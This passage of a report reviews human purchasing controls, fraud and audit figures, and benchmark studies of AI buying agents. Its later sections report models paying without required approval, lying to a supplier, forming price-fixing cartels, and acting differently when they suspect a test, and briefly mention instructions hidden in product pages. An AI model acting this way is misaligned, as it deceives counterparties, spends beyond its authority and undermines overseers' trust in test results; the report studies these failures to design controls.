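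Overrides can also lose money. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override Data-Driven Decision-Making Tools*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) found that merchants' overrides at a car parts retailer reduced profitability by nearly 6% overall. The overrides raised profitability for products whose sales were still growing, but lowered it for mature and declining ones, likely because the software has little sales history to learn from when a product is new, so a merchant's knowledge of the market adds more.

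The experiment is stronger evidence than the supermarket study on whether overrides help. Managers choose which orders to change, so a simple comparison of changed and unchanged orders mixes the effect of the change with whatever made the manager step in. The supermarket study better explains why managers disagree with the software. Neither result transfers directly to an AI agent, because an agent may also choose the product and the seller, whereas these systems handled goods the retailer already knew.

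*Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) compared more than 60,000 forecasts with outcomes at four supply-chain companies. At three of them, people's adjustments to the forecasts improved accuracy on average. Large adjustments tended to help, while small ones often made the forecast worse. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and more often went in the wrong direction, which the researchers attribute to optimism.

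For an agent that restocks a shop or an office, this supports letting staff override orders when they know something the software doesn't, such as a planned closure or a new customer, and discouraging small changes made on instinct. It also supports asking for an explanation when somebody wants to raise an order. The company should record the agent's original proposal alongside the final order, and order exactly what the agent proposed for a random sample of cheap, routine products. It can then compare that sample with the rest to find out whether staff overrides make or lose money.

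## Audits and surveys of human purchasing

Managers who override automatic stock orders usually mean well, even when their overrides lose money. Companies also have to protect themselves from buyers who steal. Their controls against theft are much older than AI agents, and fraud examiners and government auditors have collected figures on how these controls perform.

### One purchase from request to payment

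Suppose a factory technician needs a $12,000 compressor. In a company with a full set of controls, at least five people handle the purchase.

1. The technician submits a request that explains the need.
2. A manager approves it. Approval limits usually rise with rank. If a supervisor can approve up to $5,000 and the plant manager up to $25,000, this request goes to the plant manager.
3. A buyer in the purchasing department gets quotes from companies on the approved-supplier list, then sends one of them a purchase order stating the model, quantity and price.
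4. A warehouse worker checks the delivery and signs for it.
5. An accounts clerk compares the purchase order, the delivery record and the supplier's invoice, and pays only if all three agree. This check is called the three-way match.

Dividing the work like this is called segregation of duties. It prevents the buyer from claiming that a missing compressor arrived and the clerk from paying for one that nobody ordered.

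| Fraud | How it works | What usually stops it | How it can still succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake supplier | An employee sends invoices from a company that exists only on paper | Someone other than the buyer vets new suppliers, and someone else confirms delivery | The invoices are for services, so there is no delivery to count |
| Inflated invoice | A supplier bills for more than it delivered, or above the agreed price | The three-way match | The purchase order already contains the inflated price |
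| Kickback | A supplier pays the buyer for the order and recovers the money through a higher price | Competing quotes, rotation, surprise audits and tip lines | The buyer arranges the competing quotes |
| Split purchase | A buyer divides an order so that each part stays under a limit | Someone adds up orders to the same supplier | The buyer spreads the parts over several weeks or suppliers |

Kickbacks are the hardest of these to catch, because the documents can all be genuine. For example, a company can order a compressor, receive it and pay the agreed price, even though that price is $3,000 too high. Competing quotes should reveal the inflated price, but they can be a formality. GAO's *Governmentwide Purchase Cards* (2008) describes a Department of Homeland Security employee who, while buying three computers for over $8,000, asked the official who wanted them to supply two "higher priced"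 quotes from other sellers.

Companies therefore also use controls that don't depend on the documents for a single order. Job rotation moves buyers to different suppliers. During mandatory holidays, a colleague takes over the buyer's work and may notice that one company wins every order. Surprise audits give buyers no time to alter their files. A tip line lets a losing bidder or a suspicious colleague report what they have seen.

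### What fraud examiners report

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) regularly surveys its members about frauds that people commit against their employers. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. The median loss was $104,000, and the typical fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it.

Billing schemes, which include fake suppliers, inflated invoices and personal purchases, appeared in 21% of cases. They had a median loss of $90,000 and lasted 14 months. Corruption, which includes kickbacks, appeared in 45% of cases, with a median loss of $150,000. Among 117 cases in purchasing departments, 83% involved corruption and 30% a billing scheme. The three-way match is therefore weakest against corruption, the most common kind of detected fraud among buyers.

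Tips revealed 43% of the frauds, internal audit 15% and automated monitoring 3%. Employees provided 55% of the tips, customers 21% and suppliers 11%.

ACFE also compared losses at organisations that had each of 18 controls with losses at those that didn't. These six are the most relevant to purchasing:

| Control | Victims that had it | Median loss with it | Median loss without it | Median duration with and without it |
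|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management review | 71% | $84,000 | $186,000 | 10 and 18 months |
| Proactive data monitoring | 49% | $70,000 | $150,000 | 9 and 16 months |
| Code of conduct | 88% | $100,000 | $200,000 | 12 and 18 months |
| Surprise audits | 44% | $74,000 | $149,000 | 8 and 16 months |
| Job rotation or mandatory holidays | 27% | $65,000 | $128,000 | 8 and 12 months |
| Tip line | 73% | $100,000 | $150,000 | 12 and 17 months |

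These differences are associations and do not show that any one control reduces losses. Organisations with a code of conduct had half the median loss of those without one, the same difference as for surprise audits. It is more likely that organisations with a code also have better controls in general than that a document most employees read once cuts theft in half.

Each examiner described only the largest case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025, and only if the investigation was complete and had identified a likely culprit. The survey therefore leaves out frauds that nobody found and organisations whose controls prevented fraud. A company without monitoring may discover only its biggest frauds, which would make monitoring look more effective than it is.

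The 18 controls also don't include segregation of duties, approval limits or the three-way match. ACFE recommends separating duties, but its survey doesn't estimate how much money this saves.

### How often the controls fail

Random samples of purchases are better evidence of how often controls fail, and US government audits provide several. Federal agencies give employees standing authority to buy through purchase cards. The Congressional Research Service's *Misuse of Government Purchase Cards* reports that card spending grew from $527 million in fiscal year 1993 to $19.5 billion in 2011, and that many agencies failed to add adequate safeguards.

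Cardholders don't need competing quotes for purchases up to a limit called the micro-purchase threshold. The limit was $2,500 in 2006. A rule in the Federal Register (2025) raised it from $10,000 to $15,000 on 1 October 2025. For some purchases, the limit is $25,000 inside the United States and $40,000 outside it, according to the government's *Table of effective dates for MPT and SAT*.

GAO has twice drawn random samples from across the government. The second audit, GAO's *Government Purchase Cards* (2017), covered 300 of the more than 17 million small purchases that agencies made in fiscal year 2014. The tests differed slightly, but the results are roughly comparable:

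| What was missing | Purchases over $50, 2005–06 | Purchases over $2,500, 2005–06 | Purchases up to $3,000, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A proper request or authorisation | 15% | 35% | 12% |
| Proof that someone other than the cardholder received the goods | 34% | 30% | 28% |

In the first audit, 41% of purchases over $50 failed at least one of the two tests. Independent receipt had hardly improved by 2014, given margins of error of 7 to 10 percentage points.

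Smaller audits found similar gaps. USPS OIG's *Controls Over Purchase Card Facility Repairs* reports that 252 of 890 card transactions (28%) for repairs to Postal Service buildings lacked supporting documents. The rate was higher for the General Services Administration's own cards, although the agency runs the card programme for the whole government. Jackson Kelly's *Short Take* reports that 23 of 35 randomly chosen purchases (66%) lacked required documents, though such a small sample leaves a wide margin of error.

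Missing documents were a poor indicator of improper purchases. In the 2014 sample, 22% of purchases had incomplete approval records, but GAO estimated that only 2% were improper. It found five improper purchases: a $2 charge that an official approved by mistake, a split purchase, uniform items that the wrong person bought, and two purchases with no documents at all. GAO found no sign of fraud in any purchase it could judge. But a sample of 300 can't rule out a fraud rate of 1%, which would be about 170,000 purchases a year.

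An approval on file doesn't guarantee that anyone reviewed the charges. A postmaster used a government card to pay for two internet dating services over 15 months. GAO found that these were the only charges on the monthly statements, and the Postal Service authorised and paid every one. At the Forest Service, a cardholder sent $642,000 to a live-in boyfriend over six years, until a whistleblower reported it.

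### Split purchases in practice

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) accounted for about half of all federal card spending in 2014, and its Office of Inspector General (OIG) has often found split purchases. FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report* describes an audit in which 37 of 130 sampled purchases were splits. The limit was $3,000, and one cardholder bought 16 hospital bed cables for about $2,900, then bought another 16 from the same seller 22 minutes later. Another cardholder divided an order for three copier rentals into three transactions within minutes.

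Some people split purchases without realising it. At one group of VA hospitals, cardholders kept buying restroom supplies in small amounts for years after the supply contract had expired. VA OIG's *Review of Potential Misuse of Purchase Cards* found that the cardholders didn't clearly understand what a split purchase was and that the officials who approved the purchases didn't question them. VA OIG (2015) estimated that in two years VA staff made about 15,600 purchases, worth $85.6 million, that may have exceeded their authority.

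Purchases that look split can also be legitimate. GAO investigated seven suspicious cases from 2014 and found no evidence that anyone had split a purchase to avoid the rules. In one case, a cardholder paid the same company twice in a day for housing repairs, but the repairs were to different homes.

### Separating duties when an agent does the buying

An agent with a loose instruction can predict a need, choose a supplier and pay in one step. In the compressor example, it would replace the technician, the manager, the buyer and the clerk. If it also read the courier's email and marked the order as delivered, it would do all five jobs.

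Giving the five jobs to five agents adds little protection if they all run on the same model. A second person helps prevent fraud because they would have to join it knowingly and might report it instead. Even so, 49% of the frauds in ACFE's survey involved at least two people. The median loss was $55,000 for one person acting alone and $324,000 for three or more. Copies of a model can fail together without conspiring, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Bhardwaj and colleagues' tests suggest that mixing models from different companies helps only a little.

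Ordinary software is a better check on an agent than another copy of the agent. A program that compares an invoice with an agreed price list gives the same result whatever the seller writes on its page. The agent also shouldn't be able to add suppliers, change their bank details or confirm its own deliveries. A household can manage most of this by using a shop it already trusts and having someone check what arrives.

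### Setting an agent's approval limit

Companies give senior staff higher limits partly because they trust their judgement, but in ACFE's survey, frauds by owners and executives had a median loss of $475,000, compared with $50,000 for ordinary employees. Frauds by people with more than ten years at an organisation had a median loss of $200,000, four times that for people in their first year. The survey doesn't count honest staff, so it can't show whether executives or long-serving employees are more likely to steal. When they do steal, they typically take more, probably because they have more access and less supervision.

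An agent that earns a higher limit through a good record will do more damage when it fails, even if it fails no more often. An agent has no rank, so its limit should depend on its measured error rate and on how easily the principal can reverse the purchase. A $2,000 order that the company can return may need less scrutiny than a $500 one that it can't.

The government's $15,000 threshold is a poor limit for a company's agent because its latest increase was an adjustment for inflation, unrelated to how often an agent makes mistakes. GAO's low 2% figure also comes from purchases of up to $3,000 by identifiable employees, whom the government can discipline or prosecute.

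An agent can easily split purchases by accident. If it orders 16 cables and checks the stock again before the system has recorded the order, it will order 16 more. In addition to enforcing any cumulative cap, software can add up recent orders to the same supplier before each payment. It should hold suspicious orders for review instead of cancelling them, since all seven cases GAO investigated were legitimate. Giving every need a reference number would settle many of these cases without a person, because repairs to two homes would have different numbers while a repeated cable order would have the same number as the first.

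### Supplier lists and the three-way match

Approved-supplier lists work at least as well for agents as for people, because payment software can enforce them. The US government puts similar controls on the cards that pay for employees' public transport. The cards work only with certain types of merchant, and each has a monthly limit equal to the employee's benefit. GAO still counted 11 purchases on these cards as incompletely documented because no official had approved them afterwards. A later approval probably adds little when limits are this tight.

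An agent restricted to approved suppliers needs a procedure for exceptions, or it will fail to buy what is needed when a supplier runs out. VA hospitals are supposed to buy drugs through a main supplier and document an attempt to do so before buying elsewhere. VA OIG (2026) found that staff didn't always document this. In the year to March 2025, about $322.5 million of VA's $11.7 billion in drug spending went outside the main contract, according to VA OIG. An agent could automatically record every failed attempt, including the time and the supplier's reply, but someone would still have to check that it had searched for the right drug.

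The three-way match also transfers well to agents, since software can easily compare the quantities and prices on the order, delivery record and invoice. It catches a supplier that ships eight bearings and bills for ten. But it can't catch an agent's most likely mistakes, because they happen before the purchase order exists. If the agent orders a pump bearing that doesn't fit, at three times the usual price, the three records will still match. The company also needs to check the order against the original need, using information such as the pump's parts list and the bearing's normal price range.

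The delivery record has to come from outside the agent, such as from a warehouse worker or a barcode scan. Such a record is harder to get for services and software licences. For a licence renewal, login records can show whether staff still use the product, which is more informative than an email confirming the renewal.

### Rotation, surprise audits and tips

Rotating an agent's job to a person or a different model can reveal an odd preference for one supplier, and it costs less than rotating staff. Using another copy of the same model achieves nothing. A company can also run a second model on last month's purchasing needs, without letting it buy anything, and examine the orders where the two models disagree. The models may share some mistakes, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than disagreement.

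Surprise audits deter employees partly because people fear getting caught. That reason probably doesn't apply to an agent, but the audits can still deter the employees and suppliers who deal with it. They can also reveal problems that a scheduled test would miss, such as an instruction that somebody changed and planned to restore before the test.

Losing tips about fraud may be the biggest drawback of removing people from purchasing. More than half of the tips in ACFE's survey came from employees, and when an agent handles a purchase alone, no colleague is there to become suspicious. Companies can replace some of these tips by putting a contact address on every purchase order and asking suppliers to report strange requests. Warehouse staff also need a quick way to report a delivery that makes no sense, since they may be the first people to see what the agent bought.

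### Fraud through an agent

An AI agent has no personal finances, which rules out the simplest motive for setting up a fake supplier. It also makes some of the usual warning signs of fraud useless, such as living beyond one's means, which ACFE found in 39% of fraudsters.

Suppliers still have a motive to cheat when an AI agent does the buying. Instead of bribing a human buyer, a supplier can try to deceive the agent with a false discount or instructions hidden in a product page. If this works, the company overpays as it would in a kickback scheme, but nobody receives a kickback, so an investigator has no unexplained income to trace.

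An employee can also use the agent to steal. A manager could add a friend's company to the approved-supplier list and tell the agent to prefer suppliers that deliver within a day, which only the friend's company does. The agent would then order from that company, and the manager could say that the software chose the supplier. Segregation of duties should therefore apply to the people who control the agent. Whoever writes its instructions shouldn't also approve suppliers or confirm deliveries, and the company should record every change to the instructions and who made it.

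### Checking every transaction

Auditors usually work from samples because reading the documents for each purchase takes time. If an agent logs everything it does, software can check every purchase for duplicate payments, unusual prices and unapproved suppliers. Reviewing the purchases it flags is harder. FEDweek reported that auditors found 1.8 million potential duplicate payments in data on VA's more than 7 million card transactions from 2019. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take 300,000 hours, or about 150 people working for a year.

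Most purchases flagged as risky may be proper. GAO searched the 2014 data for risky purchases and selected 20 for closer review, including one from a doughnut shop and three from iTunes, and found none improper. The doughnuts were on the approved menu of a Coast Guard vessel. In another case, the cardholder and the merchant appeared to have the same name because that was how the housing department paid its inspectors. GAO had to request documents and interview officials to find this out.

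A good log can shorten this work by keeping the reason for an order with the payment record. VA's online system tracks each purchase from start to finish, and all 100 VA purchases in GAO's sample had complete records of the request or prior approval. The Department of the Interior gave cardholders blanket authority for most small purchases and didn't require a record of the request. It had no such record for 17 of its 21 sampled purchases. An agent with standing authority would leave the same gap unless its principal required it to log the reason for each order.

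Some officials approved purchases only after GAO had asked for the approvals, and one bank's system deleted approval histories after two years. An agent's log should therefore record when each entry was made, and the agent shouldn't be able to edit entries later.

The savings from automated checking are uncertain. In ACFE's survey, 49% of the organisations had proactive data monitoring, but automated monitoring was the first to detect only 3% of the frauds. This figure may understate its value, because the survey covers each examiner's largest case and monitoring may stop many frauds while they are small. Another possible explanation is that many organisations don't follow up the warnings they collect.

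People still need to review a random sample of purchases when software checks every transaction, because the software finds only the problems it has rules for. It can spot a duplicate payment but may miss a perfectly documented order for something nobody needed. A language model can write a plausible reason for every purchase, so the share with incomplete documents could fall from 22% to zero without the purchases getting any better. Reviewers should compare the agent's reasons with records it doesn't control, such as stock counts and sensor readings.

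## Experiments on whether AI agents stop where they should

Purchase records show an agent's mistakes only after it has spent the money. To find mistakes earlier, researchers test agents with simulated shops, banks and suppliers. They decide beforehand which purchases an agent should make, which it should ask about and which it should refuse, so they can count the purchases it should have made but didn't, as well as the ones it shouldn't have made.

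### How far people would let an agent go

In *Preference Is Not Permission*, Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026) tested sixteen language models as shopping agents. The researchers, who work for the Japanese fashion retailer ZOZO, identified recurring worries in real customer reviews, such as whether clothes will fit. For each worry, they wrote a case in which everything favours buying. The product suits the shopper's taste, its description settles the worry, the price is normal, the shop accepts returns and there is no hurry. They then changed one thing at a time, for example by removing the information about fit or making the sale final. Some cases combined two or more changes.

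Fifteen people judged 270 cases involving clothes and hotel rooms. Each played the part of the shopper and chose the most they would let the agent do: nothing, ask first, or buy without asking. Even when everything favoured buying, they rejected an automatic purchase in 37 of 63 answers, and in most of those 37 they wanted the agent to ask first.

The models read the same facts and named their next step, so no money changed hands. Shimizu and colleagues also varied the shopper's standing instruction, from cautious to permissive. These are the results for clothes, averaged over the sixteen models:

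| Instruction | Bought when everything was favourable | Bought when product information was missing or contradictory |
|---|---|---|
| Buy only if confident, otherwise ask | 34% | 0% |
| Buy if it clearly fits, ask when unsure | 63% | 0% |
| Complete the purchase of a suitable item | 94% | 22% |
| Buy the best match without checking if it looks suitable | 97% | 35% |
| Just buy the best match and don't check | 97% | 36% |

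The instruction works like the ordering threshold in the theory, except that the principal can't tell what probability it stands for. The models never bought on poor information under the second wording but did so about one time in five under the third, even though the change in wording looks harmless.

Nearly every model stayed within a stated price ceiling. When an otherwise suitable item cost 20% more than the ceiling, the models bought it in only 0.4% of cases. Even models that always bought below the ceiling stopped buying above it. Under the three more permissive instructions, though, price made almost no difference below the ceiling. The models bought 91% to 99% of the time whether the item cost 12% of the ceiling or 90%. A shopper who sets a $500 ceiling to allow for emergencies therefore can't count on the agent to hesitate at $450.

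The models were much less careful about final sales. Under the most cautious instruction, they declined to buy 92% of final-sale clothes without asking, but only 17% under the most permissive one. For nonrefundable hotel rooms, the figure fell from 81% to 10%. This is the clearest failure in the study, because people agreed most about final sales, and nearly all of them wanted the agent to ask first.

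In 60% of the purchases made on poor information, the model bought even though it had reported that the information was missing or contradictory, so those mistakes weren't misreadings. A low-stock warning made purchases on poor information 12 percentage points more common under the most permissive instruction, and up to 40 points more common for individual models. The models also bought 89% of the items that the case described as a poor match for the shopper's taste.

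The shopper arguably asked for part of this. The annotators gave a single answer per case, whatever the shopper's instruction, and somebody who says "don't bother checking with me" has accepted some bad purchases, though few people who say that are thinking of a nonrefundable room.

### A written policy and a second model

Shimizu and colleagues then tried giving each model a policy card, a short list of rules such as "confirm first when nonreturnable". Software wrote a separate card for each annotator, based on that person's answers. The table shows how often some of the models bought when the annotator hadn't authorised an automatic purchase:

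| Model | Without a policy card | With a policy card |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42% | 11% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51% | 17% |
| GPT-5 mini | 74% | 20% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 87% | 43% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 87% | 48% |

All sixteen models improved. The share of cases in which they bought when they should have stopped fell from 39–87% to 11–48%. However, the share of wanted purchases that they failed to make automatically rose from 15% to 36%.

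These results probably overstate how well the cards work, because the researchers tested each card on the same cases they had used to write it. The rates without a card may also be higher than usual, since the basic instructions told the models that merely recommending a product would leave the task unfinished.

A person's rules are also hard to learn from their past decisions. After 30 to 40 answers from one annotator, a simple statistical model predicted which purchases that person would allow with a median accuracy of about 79%. This was better than any single choice of AI model and instruction, but still wrong about one time in five. Rules learned from one annotator's answers about clothes also failed badly on hotel rooms, and vice versa, so a principal's past approvals of grocery orders don't teach an agent much about booking travel.

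The other remedy was to have a separate small, cheap model check each purchase before the agent made it. The model read the shopper's main worry and the product information, and judged whether the information resolved the worry. If it didn't, the agent had to ask the shopper. Applied to the recorded decisions, the check stopped every purchase made on poor information. Under the most permissive instruction, it led to 181 questions to the shopper, compared with 657 under a rule of always asking.

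The checking model was in the same class as GPT-5 mini, one of the worst buyers in the study. It probably did better as a checker because it had a narrower question to answer and no instruction to finish a purchase. A second model can therefore be useful even if it is no more capable than the first, as long as it has a different job. When the researchers relied on the buying model's own assessment of the evidence instead, they caught only 60% of the bad purchases.

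However, this check doesn't cover final sales or suspicious prices, which ordinary software could handle by holding any nonreturnable order for approval. The researchers also wrote the product information to be either clearly sufficient or clearly insufficient. This made the checker's task easier than it would be on a real shop's page, where the seller has a reason to make thin information look convincing.

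The human judgements are also an unreliable standard. All the annotators who judged a case agreed in only 20% of cases, and their agreement scored about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They were playing shoppers, not spending their own money. Two of them, who were also authors, supplied 30% of the answers, but removing those two left the main conclusions unchanged. The test didn't include Anthropic's models or the newest ones from OpenAI and Google. The comparisons between instructions are more reliable than the rates, because the same models were tested on the same cases with each instruction.

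### Paying before approval

Shoppers may disagree about when an agent should ask, but in a bank the rule can be explicit. In *Bank-World*, four models worked through 50 simulated banking tasks, eight times each. Nine of the tasks required a manager to approve a specific action and amount before the agent paid. These are the results for the attempts in which the agent did pay:

| Model | Attempts with a payment | Paid without approval | Paid a different amount from the one approved | Share in breach |
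|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 64 | 12 | 5 (too much) | 27% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 63 | 8 | 5 (too little) | 21% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61 | 11 | 0 | 18% |
| Grok 4.7 | 67 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

All five of GPT-6.1 Sol's wrong amounts were $20.47 too low and came from the same task, so they look like one misunderstanding repeated. A spending limit would never catch an underpayment, but software that pays only when the amount exactly matches an approved request would have stopped all 41 breaches in the table.

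Grok's clean record of waiting for permission calls for some caution. The simulated manager the agents had to ask also ran on Grok 4.7, and a model may work more easily with a copy of itself. The researchers replayed 15 scripted exchanges with GPT-6.1 Sol as the manager and found the same behaviour, but this tested only the manager, not the agents. Grok also completed fewer of the single-turn tasks correctly than any other model.

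Other errors would have passed an approval check. In one task, the agents had to credit a customer for two returned payments and charge the bank's fees. In 27 of 32 attempts, they deducted the fees from the credits and then charged them again. Most of these customers ended up $344.20 short. Each credit and charge looked reasonable by itself, so someone would have had to add them up to see the error. A buying agent could also count a discount or a delivery charge twice.

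In a task about dividing $40,000 among three partners, Gemini and Grok made the same mistake in 15 of their 16 attempts and produced identical wrong payments. Using these two models to check each other wouldn't have helped, even though they come from different companies. Opus and Sol got the division right every time.

The agents also stopped too early. In the single-turn tasks, they reached an acceptable decision 574 times but didn't complete the required actions in 173 of these cases (30%). A buying agent that failed this way would correctly work out that the pump needs a bearing but never send the order.

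### Sellers who cheat

*Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) gave twelve models a digital wallet and had them buy financial data, often from sellers who tried to overcharge, whereas Bank-World's agents dealt mostly with honest people. The payments were real, though most were a few cents or less. The traps included quotes above the listed price and demands to pay again for data the agent had already bought.

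Three of the newest models, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, each passed 79 of 80 payment tasks and made no payment or budget errors. Results for the others varied widely, and nine of the twelve models fell for at least one trap. Across all the models, agents paid again in 52 of 108 cases when a seller demanded a second payment, and accepted 60 of 343 quotes above the list price.

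Models from the same company could behave in opposite ways. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine demands it received for a second payment, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine. Sonnet also passed every task about staying within a budget but only 27% of those with dishonest sellers, so a principal who tested it only on budgets would have wrongly concluded that it was ready to buy.

In one of these cases, the two Claude models had each made 12 purchases when a seller demanded another $0.001 for a company filing. Sonnet paid and failed the task, spending $0.013 in total. Opus refused, bought the filing elsewhere for $0.010 and passed, spending $0.022. Paying the dishonest seller cost less this time, so Sonnet would have scored better under an error budget that counted only money lost. Counting wrong payments gives a better warning here, because a seller who gets paid twice has a reason to try again,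 perhaps for more.

Duplicate payments and inflated quotes made up 112 of the 141 successful scams. Ordinary software can easily detect both by comparing each bill with past receipts and the seller's price list.

The benchmark's estimates of waste range from $21.0 per $100 for Fable to $70.8 for GPT-6 Luna. About $19.60 of Fable's $21 came from research answers that earned less than full marks, and hardly any went to dishonest sellers. For each research question, Fable spent an average of $0.007 on data and $2.20 on running the model, so a cap on payments to sellers would have covered only 0.3% of what its research cost. The cost of running the model matters less for an agent that buys $900 bearings, but an agent that spends all day comparing paper towel prices could easily cost more than it saves.

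Chen and colleagues work for BlockRun, which sells access to the models and ran the test through its own service. They ran each task once per model.

### Counting needless caution

PayBench tests whether an AI agent stops when it should and still buys when it should. Conor Plunkett, who works at the payments company Crossmint, described the benchmark in Manifund's *Delegated AI payment safety benchmark*. It uses pairs of cases that differ in a single detail, so that the agent should stop in one and go ahead in the other. For example, an agent with a $50 limit finds a charger that costs $53.98 once shipping is added. In the matching case, the total would be within the limit. An agent that never buys anything would avoid every scam, but it would fail every case where it should go ahead.

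The document is a funding proposal and gives no results. The experiment would report both the share of cases in which the agent wrongly acted and the share in which it wrongly held back. It would separate cheap mistakes from expensive ones, and compare controls such as written policies, enforced limits and human approval on the same cases.

PayBench would keep a case that depends on unstated preferences only if at least 7 of 10 people agreed on the right answer. This makes the scoring fairer, but Shimizu's annotators disagreed often enough to suggest that it could exclude many of the purchases that cause trouble in practice. A high score would show that an agent can handle clear cases.

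### Assistants that act before anyone asks

Most of these tests start with a request, but an agent with standing authority must first notice that something needs doing. Researchers have studied this ability mainly in assistants that watch a screen, a phone or a video and decide when to step in.

*KnowU-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes tasks that give phone agents a log of a user's habits but no instruction. When the user arrives at the office in the morning, for example, the agent may order coffee, offer to order it or stay silent, and the right choice depends on the user. The benchmark also checks whether the agent drops the idea after the user says no. As of April 2026, models that handled explicit instructions well succeeded less than half the time when they had to infer what the user wanted or whether to act. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the strongest model named in that finding,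 and 80% of its failures on the tasks without instructions came from acting when it shouldn't have or not acting when it should have. Because that figure combines both kinds of error, a principal can't use it to decide whether the agent should act more or less often.

*ProAgentBench* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) separately measures precision, the share of interventions that were needed, and recall, the share of needs that the assistant noticed. Its data come from more than 500 hours of real computer use, mostly by students, and it treats the moments when people turned to an AI chatbot as the moments of need. This is practical, but it misses needs that people dealt with in some other way.

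Scoring an assistant against needs that users marked in advance can also make it look worse than it is. *ProAgent* (2025) notes that some apparent false alarms were offers of help that users might well have welcomed but hadn't marked. *HALO* (2026) points out that people may also not want an everyday assistant's help with a real need, and found that reminders were more acceptable when the assistant had looked at the relevant content first. For an agent that restocks a kitchen, this means checking the cupboard or asking about it, rather than relying only on the day of the week.

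How often an agent checks for mistakes also affects how often it raises false alarms. In *Speak When You See It* (2026), assistants watched videos of people carrying out a task and were asked every five seconds whether something was wrong, so that they could speak up about mistakes. Qwen3.8-Max raised a false alarm during 53% of the correctly performed steps, because even a low error rate adds up over many checks.

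The same arithmetic applies to buying. Suppose a household agent has a 1% chance of placing an unneeded order each time it checks a product. If it checks 50 products once a week, it will place about two unneeded orders a month; if it checks them every day, it will place about 15. The real increase may be smaller, because successive checks often repeat the same error. To estimate the number of unneeded orders, the principal needs to know both the error rate per check and the number of checks.

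*PROVIA* (2026), another study of assistants that watch for mistakes, reports its results in a better way. It sets budgets of 0.1, 0.5 and 1 false alarm per minute and gives the share of mistakes the assistant catches within each. It fixes the alarm threshold on one set of videos, then reports the false-alarm rate on another set, where it may exceed the budget. A seller of buying agents could similarly report what share of real needs its agent meets within budgets of 5, 10 and 15 unneeded orders a month, and how many unneeded orders it actually made in the test.

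### Running a simulated shop

The tests above are too short to show whether an agent's small mistakes build up. Vending-Bench 2, a simulation by the AI safety company Andon Labs, has an agent run a vending machine business for a simulated year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent orders stock, sets prices and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom are dishonest or deliver late. Its score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs.

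A run takes about 2,000 turns, compared with about 30 for typical web-browsing tests, according to a slide from an Andon Labs talk published by AI Engineer (2026). If one turn in a thousand went wrong at random, only about 14% of runs would have no errors. An agent therefore has to notice and fix its mistakes, which a short test hardly measures.

Epoch AI reports Andon Labs' estimate that a good human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year, and says that even the top models make only a small fraction of this. *RetailBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models in a simulated supermarket. Only a few lasted the full 180 days, and even the best finished well behind a policy with access to hidden information. The researchers attribute the poor results partly to agents that didn't gather enough evidence before deciding and had no consistent long-term plan.

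An agent's final balance is a useful summary for an investor, but it is a poor basis for an error budget. An agent can end up with little money because it bought too much stock, ran out of popular drinks, overpaid suppliers or charged the wrong prices, and each of these problems calls for a different control. Researchers can separate them using the simulations' records. Because the simulated demand is known, they could also count every unneeded order and every unmet need exactly.

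Vending-Bench has also revealed misconduct that no spending limit would prevent. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (June 2026), Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier about having a lower quote from a competitor. In further simulations by the company, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Claude Opus 4.8. In one run, Fable 5 ruled out price-fixing as unethical and illegal but later considered proposing it under the name "market stabilization".

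The agents are told to do whatever it takes to maximise their bank balance, which makes such behaviour more likely than if they were told to keep an office supplied. The behaviour wasn't limited to one model. In a competition in August 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 began coordinating prices by email, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. A company that tells a purchasing agent to get the lowest price should therefore read some of the agent's messages to suppliers as well as its invoices.

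### From test scores to error rates in use

Gemini 4 Argon made no payment errors in the 80 tasks of *Agent Money Benchmark*, but it broke the approval rules in 27% of its payments in the audited *Bank-World* tasks. Both results can be right, because *Agent Money Benchmark* mainly tests whether an agent can spot a bad deal, while *Bank-World* mainly tests whether it will wait for a manager. A principal can't take either figure as the model's overall error rate, because no single rate applies to every kind of purchase.

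Small samples add to the uncertainty. No errors in 80 tasks is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 3.7%, by the same formula as for the audit of 300 orders. Claude Opus 5.5 avoided a second payment in all nine cases, but its true failure rate could still be as high as 28%. Grok made 67 payments without a breach, which suggests a breach rate below about 4.4%, but those payments came from only nine tasks, so the real upper bound is higher.

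Running each task once also hides how erratic an agent is, which matters if the agent has to order the same part correctly every month. Gemini 4 Argon fully completed 19 of the 25 single-turn tasks in *Bank-World* at least once in eight attempts, but completed none of them all eight times. GPT-6.1 Sol completed eight of the tasks on all eight attempts.

Tests also contain far more traps than ordinary shopping does. Sonnet 5.5 failed 73% of the tasks with dishonest sellers. At that rate, it would make about 0.7 bad purchases per hundred if 1% of real purchases involved such a seller, and about seven if 10% did. Estimating how often an agent will be cheated therefore also requires knowing the share of dishonest sellers in the market where it will buy. That share may grow once sellers find out which agents are easy to cheat.

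Agents sometimes behave differently because they suspect they are being tested. During the development of *Bank-World*, a Gemini agent considered making a single credit of $204, then split it into $121 and $83 because it believed the grader wanted to see two deposits. On Vending-Bench, Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were only part of the simulation. Suspicion led to unwanted behaviour in both cases, but it could just as well make an agent more careful, and the test would then understate the agent's errors.

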